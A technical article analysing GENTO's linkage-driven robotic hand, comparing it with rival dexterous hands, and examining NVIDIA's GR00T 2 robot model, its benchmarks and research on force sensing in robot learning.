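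To survive knocks, a finger has to give. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 m/s, with an effective mass of 3 kg at the hand, and runs a fingertip into a table. The average force depends on the distance s over which the hand stops:

F = ½mv² ÷ s

The force averages 37.5 newtons if the finger gives way by 10 mm, but 375 newtons if it gives way by only 1 mm. With the fingertip 80 mm from the knuckle and the rod 5 mm from it, the larger force puts 6,000 newtons on the rod, the weight of about 600 kg.

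GENTO describes its transmission as resistant to impact and overload but does not explain how it works. Other designers have published several ways to protect a hand from impact. ORCA's joints pop out before they break. *CRAFT* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes fingers made of hard plastic segments with soft plastic joints. DLR's Awiwi hand had springs in its drive and withstood a blow from a 500-gram hammer. A slipping clutch would also work, though it takes up room in a finger. Springs and soft joints make a finger less precise, which offsets some of the benefit of the tight pivots.

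### Fingers that yield

A finger is backdrivable if an outside push can move it against its motor and gears. A backdrivable finger can fold out of the way on impact, and a person can guide it by hand. Its motor current is also a more reliable measure of how hard it is pressing.

Gears make a finger resist being pushed because they multiply the inertia of the motor's rotor. Let N be the gear ratio, J the rotor's inertia and α the finger's acceleration. The rotor turns N times as fast as the finger, so it has to accelerate at N × α, which takes a torque of J × N × α. Seen from the finger, the gears multiply that torque by N again:

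τ_felt = N × (J × N × α) = N²Jα

A gear ratio of 100 therefore multiplies the rotor's inertia by 10,000, as it does in an arm joint, while a ratio of 10 multiplies it by only 100. For a small rotor of 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ kg·m² and a fingertip 80 mm from the joint, a ratio of 100 is equivalent to adding 10 grams at the fingertip, and a ratio of 10 to adding 0.1 grams. A ratio of 300 is equivalent to adding 90 grams, enough to matter when a finger hits something at speed.

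A lower gear ratio makes the motor produce more heat for the same force at the finger. Pressing with 20 newtons at 80 mm from the knuckle takes 1.6 N·m of torque there. Ignoring losses, the motor has to supply 0.016 N·m at a ratio of 100 and 0.16 N·m at a ratio of 10. Ten times the torque produces 100 times the heat in the same windings. For a given motor, any gearing change that makes the finger easier to push raises the heat in the same proportion. A designer can work around this only with a better or larger motor, or with better cooling.

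Friction is the other obstacle. If a gear or screw passes on a fraction η of the work when the motor drives the finger, then the fraction it passes on when the finger drives the motor is roughly

η_back ≈ 2 − 1/η

At 90% efficiency, 89% gets through backwards. At 70% it is 57%, and at 50% nothing gets through and the finger locks.

Some designers want the joints to lock. DexLink has self-locking drives, so it can hold an object with its motors off and produce no heat, whereas a backdrivable hand has to keep current flowing for as long as it grips. *Physical AI* (2026) also describes the joints of Wuji's first hand as self-locking, although they are direct-drive.

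GENTO's pairing of linkages with backdrivable joints is unusual but not new. *MIDAS Hand* (2026) describes a 700-gram hand with 13 driven joints, low-friction rods that let the fingers yield when pushed, and parts costing less than $3,000. The paper reports the measured torque needed to push a finger back, a figure GENTO has not published for its own hand.

### More force from the same finger

GENTO also claims that an efficient linkage gives a higher rated fingertip force without a thicker finger. Lower friction is one way to achieve this. A drive that transmits 90% of the motor's torque pushes 50% harder than one that transmits 60%. It is also easier to backdrive, which is another of GENTO's aims.

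Fingertip force also depends on leverage. A rod that pulls with 400 newtons at right angles to a 5 mm lever produces 2 N·m of torque, or 25 newtons at a fingertip 80 mm away. If the finger bends until the rod meets the lever at 30°, the same pull produces half that force. A designer can arrange the rods so that the finger is strongest in the positions where it usually grips, but it will be weaker in others. GENTO does not specify the finger's position for its rating, or the force itself.

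Force ratings need careful interpretation. *Physical AI* points out that a maximum fingertip force doesn't indicate how long a hand can sustain it. Honda's *MULTI-FINGERED HAND* gives more information than most, listing a continuous fingertip force of 50 newtons and a hold duration of 150 seconds. In 雷峰网's *伯牙智能刘欣：GPT-6 之后，轮到硬件拖机器人后腿了* (2026), Liu Xin, founder of the Chinese hand maker Boya, says that most makers rate the thumb at about 1 kg of force and that some of those thumbs can't reach it. A human thumb manages about 10 kg, and Liu claims 3 kg for Boya's.

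More force also makes the other problems harder. The added load wears the small pivots, which brings back the play. If the force comes from higher gearing, the finger becomes stiffer to push, and if it comes from more current, the hand gets hotter. GENTO's four claims could all be true of one hand, but to show this the company would have to publish the fingertip force, backdrive torque, play and temperature, all measured on the same hand with the same gears.

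### What "MIT" control means

GENTO says the hand supports "MIT force/position hybrid control". For each joint, the robot's computer sends the motor driver five numbers, and the driver puts them into the same joint-level impedance law as for Unitree's Z1 arm:

τ = Kp(q_d − q) + Kd(q̇_d − q̇) + τ_ff

q_d and q are the desired and actual angles, and q̇_d and q̇ are the corresponding speeds. Kp is the stiffness, Kd is the damping, and τ_ff is the extra torque.

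The name comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where in the late 2010s a student, Benjamin Katz, designed the motors for a small four-legged robot called Mini Cheetah. The driver received all five numbers in a single eight-byte message, with 16 bits for the angle and 12 for each of the others. Katz published the design, and Chinese motor makers adopted the message format and called it "MIT mode". The label doesn't mean that MIT helped develop GENTO's hand.

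Suppose a finger closes on an egg with a stiffness of 1 N·m per radian, and its target angle is 0.2 radians past the point where it touches the shell. The driver applies 0.2 N·m, which produces 2.5 newtons at a fingertip 80 mm from the joint. If the egg is 5 mm narrower than expected, the finger closes further and the force drops to about 1.7 newtons. Setting Kp to zero and τ_ff to 0.2 N·m keeps the force at 2.5 newtons for an egg of any size, but if the egg slips out, the finger keeps closing until it hits something. Setting everything to zero makes the finger limp, so a person can pose it.

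MIT mode adds a spring term, a damping term and a torque term at each joint, so "hybrid" describes it only loosely. In robotics textbooks, hybrid control means controlling force in some directions and position in the others, as when a robot presses a cloth against a table while moving it across the surface.

The formula also gives only the commanded torque. If it takes 0.05 N·m to overcome friction in the finger, a command of 0.2 N·m can produce from 0.15 to 0.25 N·m when the finger is at rest, or about 1.9 to 3.1 newtons on the egg. MIT mode therefore works much better in a backdrivable hand, and better still with a force sensor. GENTO presents the hand as the top level of a system built on Tianji's torque sensors, but does not say whether the fingers contain any.

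Several rivals offer the same mode. According to eHangzhou, BrainCo's Revo 3 has it alongside position, impedance and zero-torque modes, all running at 500 Hz. *Physical AI* lists it for the Sharpa Wave, which has 22 degrees of freedom, and warns that anyone who records training data also has to save the stiffness, damping and torque limits. If a policy later runs with other settings, the same commands produce different forces.

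### The competition in 2026

GENTO's hand has many competitors. More than 20 companies showed dexterous hands at a Shanghai trade fair in July, according to Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026). The table compares the prototype with six hands that other makers launched or exhibited in 2026. A dash means the coverage gives no figure.

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Drive | Fingertip force | Touch sensing | Other figures |
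|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENTO prototype | 21, motors not specified | Linkages | – | – | Backdrivable |
| Inspire RH5MK1 | 22, all driven | Motors in the joints | – | Fingers and palm, 0.005 N resolution | 0.05 N·m to backdrive; 5 open-close cycles a second |
| WUJI Hand 2 | 20 | Motors in the joints | About 15 N | Yes | Under 600 g; force control at 1 kHz |
| Xynova Flex 2 | 23 | Tendons, plus motors in the palm | 20 N or more | – | 400 g palm; 2 cycles a second |
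| TARS DexHand | 21 | Motors with low gearing | – | – | Follows the human skeleton at full scale |
| ROBOTERA XHAND 1 Pro | 21, all driven | Motors in the joints | – | 18 sensors, 0.01 N | – |
| BrainCo Revo 3 | 21 | Motors in the joints | 20 N in a pinch | Palm and fingertips, 0.01 N | Backdrivable; 3 cycles a second |

Nearly all of these figures come from the makers. EconoTimes' *Agile Robots’ Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026) reports the WUJI Hand 2's touch sensing and control rate from NVIDIA's listing. The hand's weight and force are from Pei, who gives one set of figures for both generations. Xynova's 400 grams is for the palm only, without the motors behind it, so the Flex 2 may not be lighter than the others once it is on an arm.

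Inspire's hand is the most useful comparison because Gasgoo reports a number for its backdrivability, 0.05 N·m at the knuckle. That corresponds to 0.6 newtons at a fingertip 80 mm away, so a push equal to the weight of about 60 grams moves the finger. GENTO's hand is the only one in the table driven purely by linkages. The design is an advance if it matches Inspire's figure and also exceeds 20 newtons at the fingertip. Without those two numbers, its main distinction is that it meets the same specification with a different mechanism.

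ROBOTERA has since moved towards fewer independent joints. On 16 November it released the XHAND 1 Pro-U, a version that fits NVIDIA's recording glove, in a limited run of 40. According to Gasgoo's *ROBOTERA Launches High-DoF Dexterous Hand, Integrates With NVIDIA GR00T 2 Ecosystem* (2026), its four fingertips no longer move independently but are driven by linkages. The thumb lost a degree of freedom so that the glove would fit people better, and the palm gained one. Matching the glove's joints can matter more than having the most motors when a maker wants its hand to copy human movements.

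GENTO has not published its hand's weight, size, speed, range of movement, fingertip force, lifetime, price or sale date. It also doesn't mention touch sensors, which most of the hands in the table have. Some of these gaps are normal for a prototype. Price could decide who buys the hand. Pei reports a price of about $6,500 for Unitree's 22-DoF Dex5-S, while *MIDAS Hand* puts the Sharpa Wave at about $50,000.

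### What outsiders found in an Inspire hand

Customers can measure much of this themselves once a hand is on sale. In *Characterization, Analytical Planning, and Hybrid Force Control for the Inspire RH56DFX Hand*, Tan, Xie and Correll (2026) of the University of Colorado Boulder tested a popular hand with six driven joints that costs about $8,000. Its force readings are on a scale from 0 to 1,000 with no units.

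They pressed each finger against a force gauge at settings 25 units apart, twice each, and fitted a straight line. For the index finger the result was

F = 0.0075 × reading − 0.414

in newtons. A reading of 1,000 is therefore about 7.1 newtons on the index finger. On the middle finger it is 6.5, and on the thumb 12.9. Software that sends every finger the same number makes the thumb push nearly twice as hard as the others.

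They then drove a finger into a rigid cube at seven speeds and with five force limits, 20 times for each combination. At high speed the force reached as much as 17 times the limit the user had set, an overshoot of 1,618%. The cause was a 66-millisecond delay between a command and the first sign of a response. A fingertip moving at 0.1 m/s covers 6.6 mm in that time, and the finger did not slow down as it neared its target.

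Tan, Xie and Correll fixed most of this in software. The finger moves fast until it is close to the object and then slowly the rest of the way, which kept the overshoot near that of the slowest speed. This requires a rough estimate of the object's position. They also found that the linkages move the fingertips along arcs, so the hand has to tilt by up to 49° between a wide pinch and a closed one. With the tilt calculated in advance and the new force control, the hand succeeded in 87% of 300 grasps on 15 objects, including an egg and a raspberry. It put a peg in a hole in 65% of attempts, compared with 10% for a method that used only a force sensor at the wrist.

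The software started with the size and position of each object, so these success rates are higher than a robot with ordinary cameras would likely achieve. The force measurements don't depend on this information. GENTO's low-friction, backdrivable fingers should overshoot less than Inspire's, but a long delay would make them overshoot too, and GENTO gives no figure for the hand's delay.

### Unused hands and broken hands

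Liu Xin told 雷峰网 that most of the roughly 20,000 dexterous hands sold in China in 2025 were sitting unused. Liu said they were mounted on a humanoid for a few shows and then put away. Laboratories bought the better ones, and some owners were afraid to use them. The sales figure is close to the market estimate of 19,200 that Pei cites, but the claim that most hands sit unused is Liu's impression, not a survey result.

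It is also weaker evidence about hands like GENTO's than it seems. Pei reports that in 2025 Inspire shipped more than 10,000 of its RH56 hands, which have six driven joints. If that figure is right, at least half of the hands in Liu's total were simple ones, which Liu agrees are good mainly for waving. A hand with many joints might sit idle for a different reason, such as its price or the fear of breaking it.

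Liu says expensive hands last one or two weeks of use, or a month or two at most. The motors and gears usually fail first, because the gear teeth have to be tiny to fit in a finger. Most makers offer a six-month warranty, and Liu says some set aside the cost of three hands for each one they sell. Liu, who is promoting a rival 22-DoF hand driven mainly by tendons, still doesn't think reliability is the most urgent problem. Liu argues that early iPhones needed charging every day, but people bought them for what they could do.

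Zhongke Huisi, another maker, has the same complaint. In *打磨灵巧手，锤炼成熟的机器人“小脑”*, a 科技日报 article on the company, 张佳星 (2026) writes that hands with many joints and touch sensing cost well over 100,000 yuan and last less than three months in continuous factory work. The company's chairman, Zhang Zhengtao, says its own hands completed a million movements without a failure.

Other makers have also responded to critics with high cycle counts. Wuji and DexRobot claim more than 300,000 cycles, and Honda claims more than 450,000. These figures mostly support the critics' case. According to Pei, a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. At that rate, 300,000 cycles would last 30 to 38 days, and 450,000 would last 45 to 56. Only Zhongke Huisi's figure of one million cycles would last more than three months, at 100 to 125 days.

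The comparison is rough because makers rarely specify what counts as a cycle. Closing an empty hand wears it far less than lifting a heavy box, and Pei cites integrators who saw some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object. The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. ORCA completed 10,000 cycles in its endurance test, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the silicone skin on two fingertips began to degrade after 2,000 to 4,000 cycles, and sensor wires on three snapped after 4,500 to 7,000. The fingers still moved, but a policy that relied on touch would have stopped working properly long before the test ended.

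Liu's interviewer raised a more basic objection, that a simple two-jaw gripper can already do 70% or 80% of tasks. Liu answered that new uses appear only after the hardware improves, and gave the example of small factories near Shenzhen that have to turn each part over to inspect every side under a microscope. Asked separately how many fingers a hand needs, Liu said at least four, because a hand with fewer can't hold a power screwdriver steady while pulling the trigger. That is a fair argument for more fingers, though a factory can also bolt the screwdriver to the arm. A many-jointed hand makes most sense where the tool changes often, and there it has to survive all-day use. In September, Inspire's strategy head, Liu Wenrui, listed reliability and the lack of common test standards among the industry's main problems. GENTO claims its hand resists impact and overload, which is relevant to reliability,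 but gives no cycle count or test load.

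## NVIDIA's GR00T 2 on a Marvin Pro

NVIDIA launched GR00T 2 at CoRL on 9 November, the day before GENTO announced its hand. According to GENTO, NVIDIA demonstrated the model on a Marvin Pro and other robots. This is better publicity for Tianji than anything on its own stand, because an outside laboratory used the arms for a hard task. How much credit the arms deserve depends on which parts of the task the model handles and which parts the robot's own controllers handle.

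### Predicting pictures along with movements

Many recent general-purpose policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on still pictures and text from the internet, then train it on robot recordings.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026), an NVIDIA paper, describes gaps in what a VLA can do. A VLA can carry a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because internet data covers what she looks like and robot data covers how to carry a can. But it can't untie a shoelace unless its robot data includes that movement, because still pictures don't show how a lace behaves when someone pulls it.

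A world action model, which predicts video as well as movements, usually starts from a video generator instead. DreamZero, the model in Ye and colleagues' paper, has 14 billion parameters and takes in recent camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's posture. On a two-armed robot, it outputs 48 movement commands, enough for 1.6 seconds, and a video of what the cameras should see during that time.

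In symbols, the model learns

p(video, actions | now) = p(video | now) × p(actions | video, now)

where "now" stands for the three inputs. The first factor on the right covers what should happen next, such as a plug sliding into a socket. The second covers which commands would make the robot produce that video. Footage of people can teach the first factor, since human hands and robot hands move a plug in much the same way. The second requires recordings that include a robot's commands.

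DreamZero uses one network for both factors instead of a separate model for each, which Ye and colleagues believe keeps the commands closer to the video. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) therefore treats DreamZero's output as a single object, a short video paired with a sequence of actions.

### From noise to a command

DreamZero produces both outputs by gradually turning random numbers into useful ones, a method called flow matching. During training, a program takes a correct value z₁ from a recording and a random value z₀, and mixes them:

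z_t = t × z₁ + (1 − t) × z₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the correct value. The model receives the mixture and has to predict the difference

v = z₁ − z₀

Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared error of this prediction.

Suppose the correct command for one joint is 0.8 and the random starting value is −0.4. If the model correctly predicts the difference of 1.2 and adds a quarter of it in each of four steps, the value goes from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. DreamZero does this for all 48 commands and a compressed form of the video at the same time.

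In its simplest form, DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to calculate 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut the calculation time to 0.15 seconds by using faster chips, reusing earlier results and reducing the number of steps from 16 to one. The robot carries out its previous commands while the model works on the next ones. Fresh camera images then replace the predicted ones, so mistakes in one predicted video don't carry over into the next.

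GR00T 2 has a smaller version, Turbo, for humanoids that need to respond quickly. According to 易, Turbo takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on the Jetson Thor computer inside a Unitree G1 humanoid. 易 also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general reasoning model, averaged 18.56 seconds per decision in an NVIDIA robot test, about 150 times as long.

Even 124 milliseconds is about ten times as long as the force took to peak in the earlier collision example, so the arm's own controllers still have to soften any impact.

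### How much the video helps

To test their approach, Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and two VLAs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on the same set of about 500 hours of teleoperation. The data came from an AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms. They then tried the models in new places with new objects, making 80 attempts at ten kinds of task from the training data and 80 at ten kinds absent from it. They gave partial credit for progress on each attempt.

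DreamZero averaged 62.2% progress on the familiar tasks, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On the new tasks, which included ironing and untying shoelaces, the averages were 39.5% and 16.3%. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

A model's average progress can be much higher than its success rate. In a separate test on a Franka arm, with 20 new tasks and two attempts at each, DreamZero averaged 49% progress but completed only nine of its 40 attempts (22.5%). GR00T N1.6 completed five and π0.5 completed three.

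The advantage was smaller when the models were trained on many hours of data for a particular task. After extra training on 33 hours of shirt folding and 40 hours of table clearing, DreamZero and the better VLA did about equally well. DreamZero was clearly better at packing fruit, which had only 12 hours of data. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that video makes up for missing robot data.

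Most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in its predicted video. When the video showed the hand moving to the wrong place, the real hand moved there too. Ye and colleagues conclude that a better video generator would make a better robot policy.

GR00T 2 builds on Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of video and world models. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports an experiment with Cosmos 3 that compared two policies trained with the same robot data, computing power and recipe. One started from a basic model, and the other from a model that had also learned from many kinds of action data. On RoboLab, a set of simulated tasks, the first succeeded 28.1% of the time and the second 36.8%. NVIDIA credits the architecture, but the extra data could explain the gain at least as well because the starting models had different earlier training.

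### Fifty years of recordings

GR00T 2's pretraining data add up to about 436,500 hours. 易 gives the breakdown, and 东方财富网's *英伟达发布新一代世界动作模型GR00T 2* (2026) attributes nearly identical figures to NVIDIA.

| Kind of data | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First-person video of people | 403,000 | 92.3% |
| Demonstrations with a handheld gripper | 10,000 | 2.3% |
| Robot teleoperation | 23,500 | 5.4% |

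A handheld gripper is a robot's gripper that a person carries and uses to pick things up, which makes it possible to record a robot's fingers at work without using a robot arm. NVIDIA has already released 100,000 hours of the human video, about a quarter of the total.

In one controlled experiment, NVIDIA increased the amount of human video, and the model's average progress on 72 tasks with real robots rose from 50% to 70%. This is good evidence that footage without robot commands can improve a robot's behaviour, though the gain in completed tasks could be larger or smaller than 20 points.

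### What "at least once" means

Docca reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks "at least once without task-specific demonstrations". A task counts as completed even if the robot succeeded once and failed every other time, so the figure isn't a success rate.

If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

More attempts therefore raise the score without any improvement in the robot. If all 50 tasks were equally hard, these success rates would each lead to about 40 tasks completed at least once:

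| Attempts per task | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 8% |

易 puts the average success rate without demonstrations at 40%. Docca's summary has no such figure, so the 40% may be a confusion with the 40 tasks. The two numbers are compatible, though. If the robot had three attempts per task and a 40% chance each time, it would succeed at least once 78% of the time. Neither Docca nor 易 states how many attempts NVIDIA made. The number may be in NVIDIA's whitepaper on GR00T 2, which *Atomic Policy* (2026) cites.

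### One demonstration or five

In the other two headline results, GR00T 2 averaged a 71% success rate across the 50 tasks with one demonstration per task, and 95% with five. 易 adds that the target robot had never done these tasks before. Five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and adapting the model took about half an hour on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card.

For a laboratory, this may be the most useful result of the launch. Recording five demonstrations of a task takes under three minutes, so recording them for all 50 tasks takes less than two and a half hours. DreamZero's extra training a few months earlier used 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations for each task, although those tasks were longer.

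The 95% success rate also covers only brief tasks, since demonstrations lasted at most 36 seconds on average. If a job consists of ten such tasks in a row, a robot that succeeds at each one 95% of the time finishes the job about 60% of the time. At 71% per task, it finishes about 3% of the time. The 95% is also an average, so some tasks may have much lower success rates. For example, 45 tasks that always succeed and five that fail half the time would average 95% as well.

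According to 易, NVIDIA had a robot assemble three kinds of toy, 100 times each. With GR00T 2 alone, the robot succeeded 71 to 84 times, depending on the toy. When a reasoning model also planned the work, checked progress and called on other tools after a dropped part, the robot succeeded 97 or 98 times, so most of the failures were recoverable. The test gives little evidence about jobs in which the first mistake breaks something.

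NVIDIA also tested X-Adapt, its method for teaching a robot a task from demonstrations by people or other robots. With only human demonstrations of the task, one robot placed and wetted filter paper in a laboratory funnel in 65% of attempts. A YAM, a light research arm, assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after people had demonstrated the job with a handheld gripper. The model still needed some general data about these robots' own movements to adapt to their bodies.

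### Making banana yogurt

The Marvin Pro demonstration also involved learning from people. According to GENTO, researchers recorded hand movements with a wearable exoskeleton and transferred the skill to the robot, which used two hands to prepare banana yogurt. Gasgoo describes the equipment in an article about ROBOTERA, the Beijing company whose hand fits NVIDIA's system.

The exoskeleton, GEAR DexUMI, is a glove-like frame that a person wears while handling real objects. Its joints correspond one to one with those of ROBOTERA's XHAND 1 Pro-U, and its contact surfaces and wrist camera position also match. When the wearer bends a finger, the robot's finger can copy the recorded angle, and the wrist camera records the banana from the same position as the robot's camera will.

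The exoskeleton lets its wearer feel the banana, which is difficult in teleoperation. Someone guiding a distant robot has to judge from a screen whether an object is slipping, and so works slowly. Recording with the exoskeleton also doesn't require the robot, so several people could record demonstrations at once.

The frame covers only the hand. For the arm, the system presumably records the wrist's path, and software converts it into joint angles, as in teleoperation.

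For the task itself, GR00T 2 trained only on the exoskeleton recordings, without any teleoperation of the robot. Gasgoo gives the rates at which it completed three whole tasks:

| Task | GR00T 2 | GR00T 1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing banana yogurt | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Scooping cereal | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Striking a match and lighting a lamp | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The article doesn't give the number of attempts. If it was the same for all three tasks, it must have been a multiple of 20 for the success rates to be exactly 60%, 80% and 75%. Twelve successes in 20 attempts, or 60%, would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

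A 60% success rate means the robot fails two attempts in five, but it is respectable for a task with several steps. If making the yogurt takes six steps and each works 92% of the time, the robot completes the recipe in 61% of attempts.

### Tianji's arms and ROBOTERA's hands

GENTO says Tianji supplied the arms and the custom head and body. The arms are presumably the standard Marvin Pro's M6s, but GENTO doesn't specify the model.

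The Marvin Pro's hands were probably made by ROBOTERA. GENTO, which is developing a hand of its own, mentions only "two dexterous hands". ROBOTERA (2026) announced that its XHAND 1 Pro-U featured in NVIDIA's DexUMI demonstration, and Gasgoo links two of these hands to the banana yogurt task. This identification assumes that NVIDIA did not have two robots preparing banana yogurt with hands from different makers.

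The evidence for Tianji's part comes from GENTO alone. In the launch post, Docca names 13 of NVIDIA's partners but not Tianji, and Gasgoo's article doesn't name the maker of the arms. There is little reason to doubt GENTO, since it published a picture from NVIDIA's video and anyone who knows the robot could contradict a false claim. But supplying a robot is a much smaller role than helping to develop the model. The word "power" in GENTO's heading also overstates Marvin Pro's role in NVIDIA's demonstrations, since other tests ran on YAM arms and a Unitree humanoid.

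### Whether the model receives torque readings

GENTO bases its case for its arms on torque sensing, so whether GR00T 2 receives the torque readings is important. The published descriptions don't make this clear, but the model probably works without them.

GR00T 2's predecessor, DreamZero, takes in images, words and the robot's posture. Ye and colleagues mention force feedback and touch only as signals that future world action models might predict. GR00T 2's human video contains no force or touch data. The yogurt-making demonstrations can't include torque readings from a Marvin's joints, because a person wearing the exoskeleton has no Marvin arm attached.

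The exoskeleton records fingertip force, and ROBOTERA removed an unreliable touch module from the hand's palm to reduce noise in the data. This suggests that ROBOTERA expects some models to use touch, but Gasgoo doesn't report whether GR00T 2 did here.

The arms' torque sensors could have been useful even if the model never received their readings. If the policy sent a spoon slightly too low, an impedance controller set to low stiffness would keep it from pressing hard on the bowl. But NVIDIA may have used plain position control, and none of the accounts gives a stiffness setting.

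### Credit for the model and the arms

The results in the table are much stronger evidence about the model than about the arms. According to Gasgoo, NVIDIA tested all three models under the same conditions. The older models also had good arms and hands but failed every time, so good hardware was not enough by itself. The gap is also too large to explain by chance. If GR00T 2 and one of the older models were equally good and each made 20 attempts at the yogurt, all 12 successes would go to GR00T 2 about once in 44,000 experiments.

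The comparison supports the conclusion that GR00T 2 could learn a long two-handed robot task from recordings of a person's hands, which is impressive. It doesn't prove that the older models are useless at such tasks. They may need demonstrations from the robot itself, and NVIDIA chose a test without any.

The demonstration shows that the arms can follow a learned policy accurately enough to finish such a task. It also shows that they work with another company's hands and a third company's software, which is important to laboratories. None of this depends specifically on torque sensing. To test the value of torque sensing, NVIDIA would have to keep the model, hands and recipe the same and either switch off the torque feedback or repeat the task on arms without torque sensors. Striking the match would be the best of the three tasks for this, since too little pressure doesn't light it and too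 much snaps it.

### The promised code and weights

Other groups will be able to run such tests if NVIDIA releases the model as planned. By mid-November, NVIDIA had published the 100,000 hours of human video and the design of the exoskeleton. 易 reported that the code and the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would follow in December. Maldonado (2026) noted on 18 November, in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, that the code and weights still had no licence. The licence terms will determine whether a company such as GENTO can put the model in a robot it sells or only experiment with it.

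In a 1 December press release, NVIDIA listed GR00T 2 among its open models. It had already called the model open at the November launch, so the label doesn't establish that anyone can download the weights, and it is unclear whether they had been released by 5 December. Once they are released, a laboratory that owns Marvin arms will need only a few minutes of demonstrations to compare the same policy on soft and stiff arms.

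## Whether force data helps robots learn

GENTO argues for measuring force because a robot without force sensing, it claims, can't adapt when a part resists. This claim is about the controller that carries out a movement. GENTO also makes a claim about the data a policy learns from, which is that such a robot's recordings lack the signals that describe contact. It says the robot "cannot contribute useful data to training".

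A robot can have either force control or force data without the other. An impedance controller can soften a collision while the policy receives only images, and a policy can read a force sensor on an arm with a stiff position controller. An experiment that changes both the controller and the policy's access to force data at once can't show which change helped.

The first claim has fairly good support, although force sensing isn't the only way to get the benefit. Hughes's robot, for example, lifted objects more often with a springy gripper and no change of policy. *Learning to Leverage Compliance* (2026) describes a policy that uses admittance control, in which the arm measures a force and moves in response. The robot inserted an aviation connector and a computer power plug more efficiently and with lower peak forces. With a third connector, which it could already insert, the main gain was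 gentler contact. The paper compares complete systems, so the benefit of admittance control alone is unclear. It also notes that the last push on a connector needs a certain amount of force, so the gentlest attempt isn't always the best.

### What each sensor can show

A policy can receive force readings from the arm's joints, the wrist or the fingertips. At the joints, the useful part is what remains after the controller subtracts the torque it expects from the arm's own weight and movement:

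τ_contact = τ_measured − τ_expected = JᵀF

F is the force and torque on the hand, and Jᵀ is the transposed Jacobian from the impedance calculation. In *TA-VLA*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) recorded these torques while an arm plugged in a charger. The curves were nearly flat before contact, fluctuated a little when the plug missed the socket, and spiked when it went in.

Joint torque can't show how a grasped object is slipping. Suppose a gripper holds a 200-gram bottle 0.6 metres from the shoulder, which puts a torque of 1.2 N·m on the shoulder joint. If the bottle slides slowly straight down between the fingers, the torque stays the same, because the fingers still carry the whole weight at the same distance. If it slides one centimetre outwards, the torque rises by 0.02 N·m, which GENTO says is the smallest change Tianji's joints can detect. The torque changes substantially only when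 the bottle falls.

The arm's joints can't measure grip strength either. Two fingers squeezing an egg push in opposite directions with equal force, so the forces cancel before they reach the wrist. Zhang and colleagues also show that a push on the whole gripper puts no torque on the joint that opens and closes it, so that joint can't measure the push.

A wrist sensor gives cleaner readings of the force at the tool, but it can't measure grip strength either. *ContactDP* (Xing, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses one mounted between an industrial arm and its gripper to help insert electrical connectors.

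Fingertip sensors can show where an object touches the skin, how large the contact area is and, in some designs, which way the object drags the skin. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) worked with three types of sensor in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*. Piezoresistive sensors change resistance under pressure, magnetic ones detect how a magnetic field shifts when soft skin deforms, and optical ones film the deformation from inside the fingertip.

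The direction matters for slipping. An object starts to slip when

F_drag > μ × F_grip

where μ is the friction coefficient. The 200-gram bottle puts about 1 newton of drag on each of two fingers, so with μ = 0.5 each finger has to press with at least 2 newtons. A sensor that measures both forces can show that a grip is close to its limit before anything moves. One that measures only pressure can't, a limitation that Sarusi (2026), in *GIFT*, acknowledges in a glove with pressure sensors.

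*OpenTac* (2026) compared drag-sensing fingertips with pressure sensors on a low-cost SO-101 arm, using policies that had no cameras. The policies with drag-sensing fingertips inserted pegs and plugs more often.

Fingertip sensors don't detect contact with the forearm or elbow. If a held plug hits the rim of a socket, they detect the collision only through how the plug shifts against the skin.

### Policies with and without force

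Two more studies compared policies with and without force readings. *FACTR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the joint torque sensors in Franka Panda arms. *ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an arm's own estimate of the force and torque at its tool. The table compares their average success rates with those of the three studies above.

| Study | Force signal | Tasks | Without force | With readings added | Best version |
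|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Joint torque sensors | Lifting, pivoting, moving fruit and rolling dough, with unfamiliar objects | 21% | 61% | 88% |
| Yu and colleagues | Estimated force at the tool | Plugs, USB, wiping, peeling, pumping | 37% | 40% | 61% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Motor current | Plugs, USB, unplugging, buttons, door handles | 23% | – | 86% |
| Xing and colleagues | Wrist, then also fingertips | Three electrical connectors | 59% | 90% (wrist) | 98% (both) |
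| Han and colleagues | Fingertip touch | 26 tasks, average of four policies | 41% | 49% | 62% |

The percentages from Han and colleagues include partial credit, whereas the others mostly count completed tasks.

Liu and colleagues give the most direct evidence for joint torque sensors. Their policies learned from 50 demonstrations and made 5 to 10 attempts with each object. On familiar objects, the policies did about equally well with and without force, except when rolling dough, which the camera-only policy squashed and never rolled. The images look much the same during rolling, but the torque rises and falls with each stroke.

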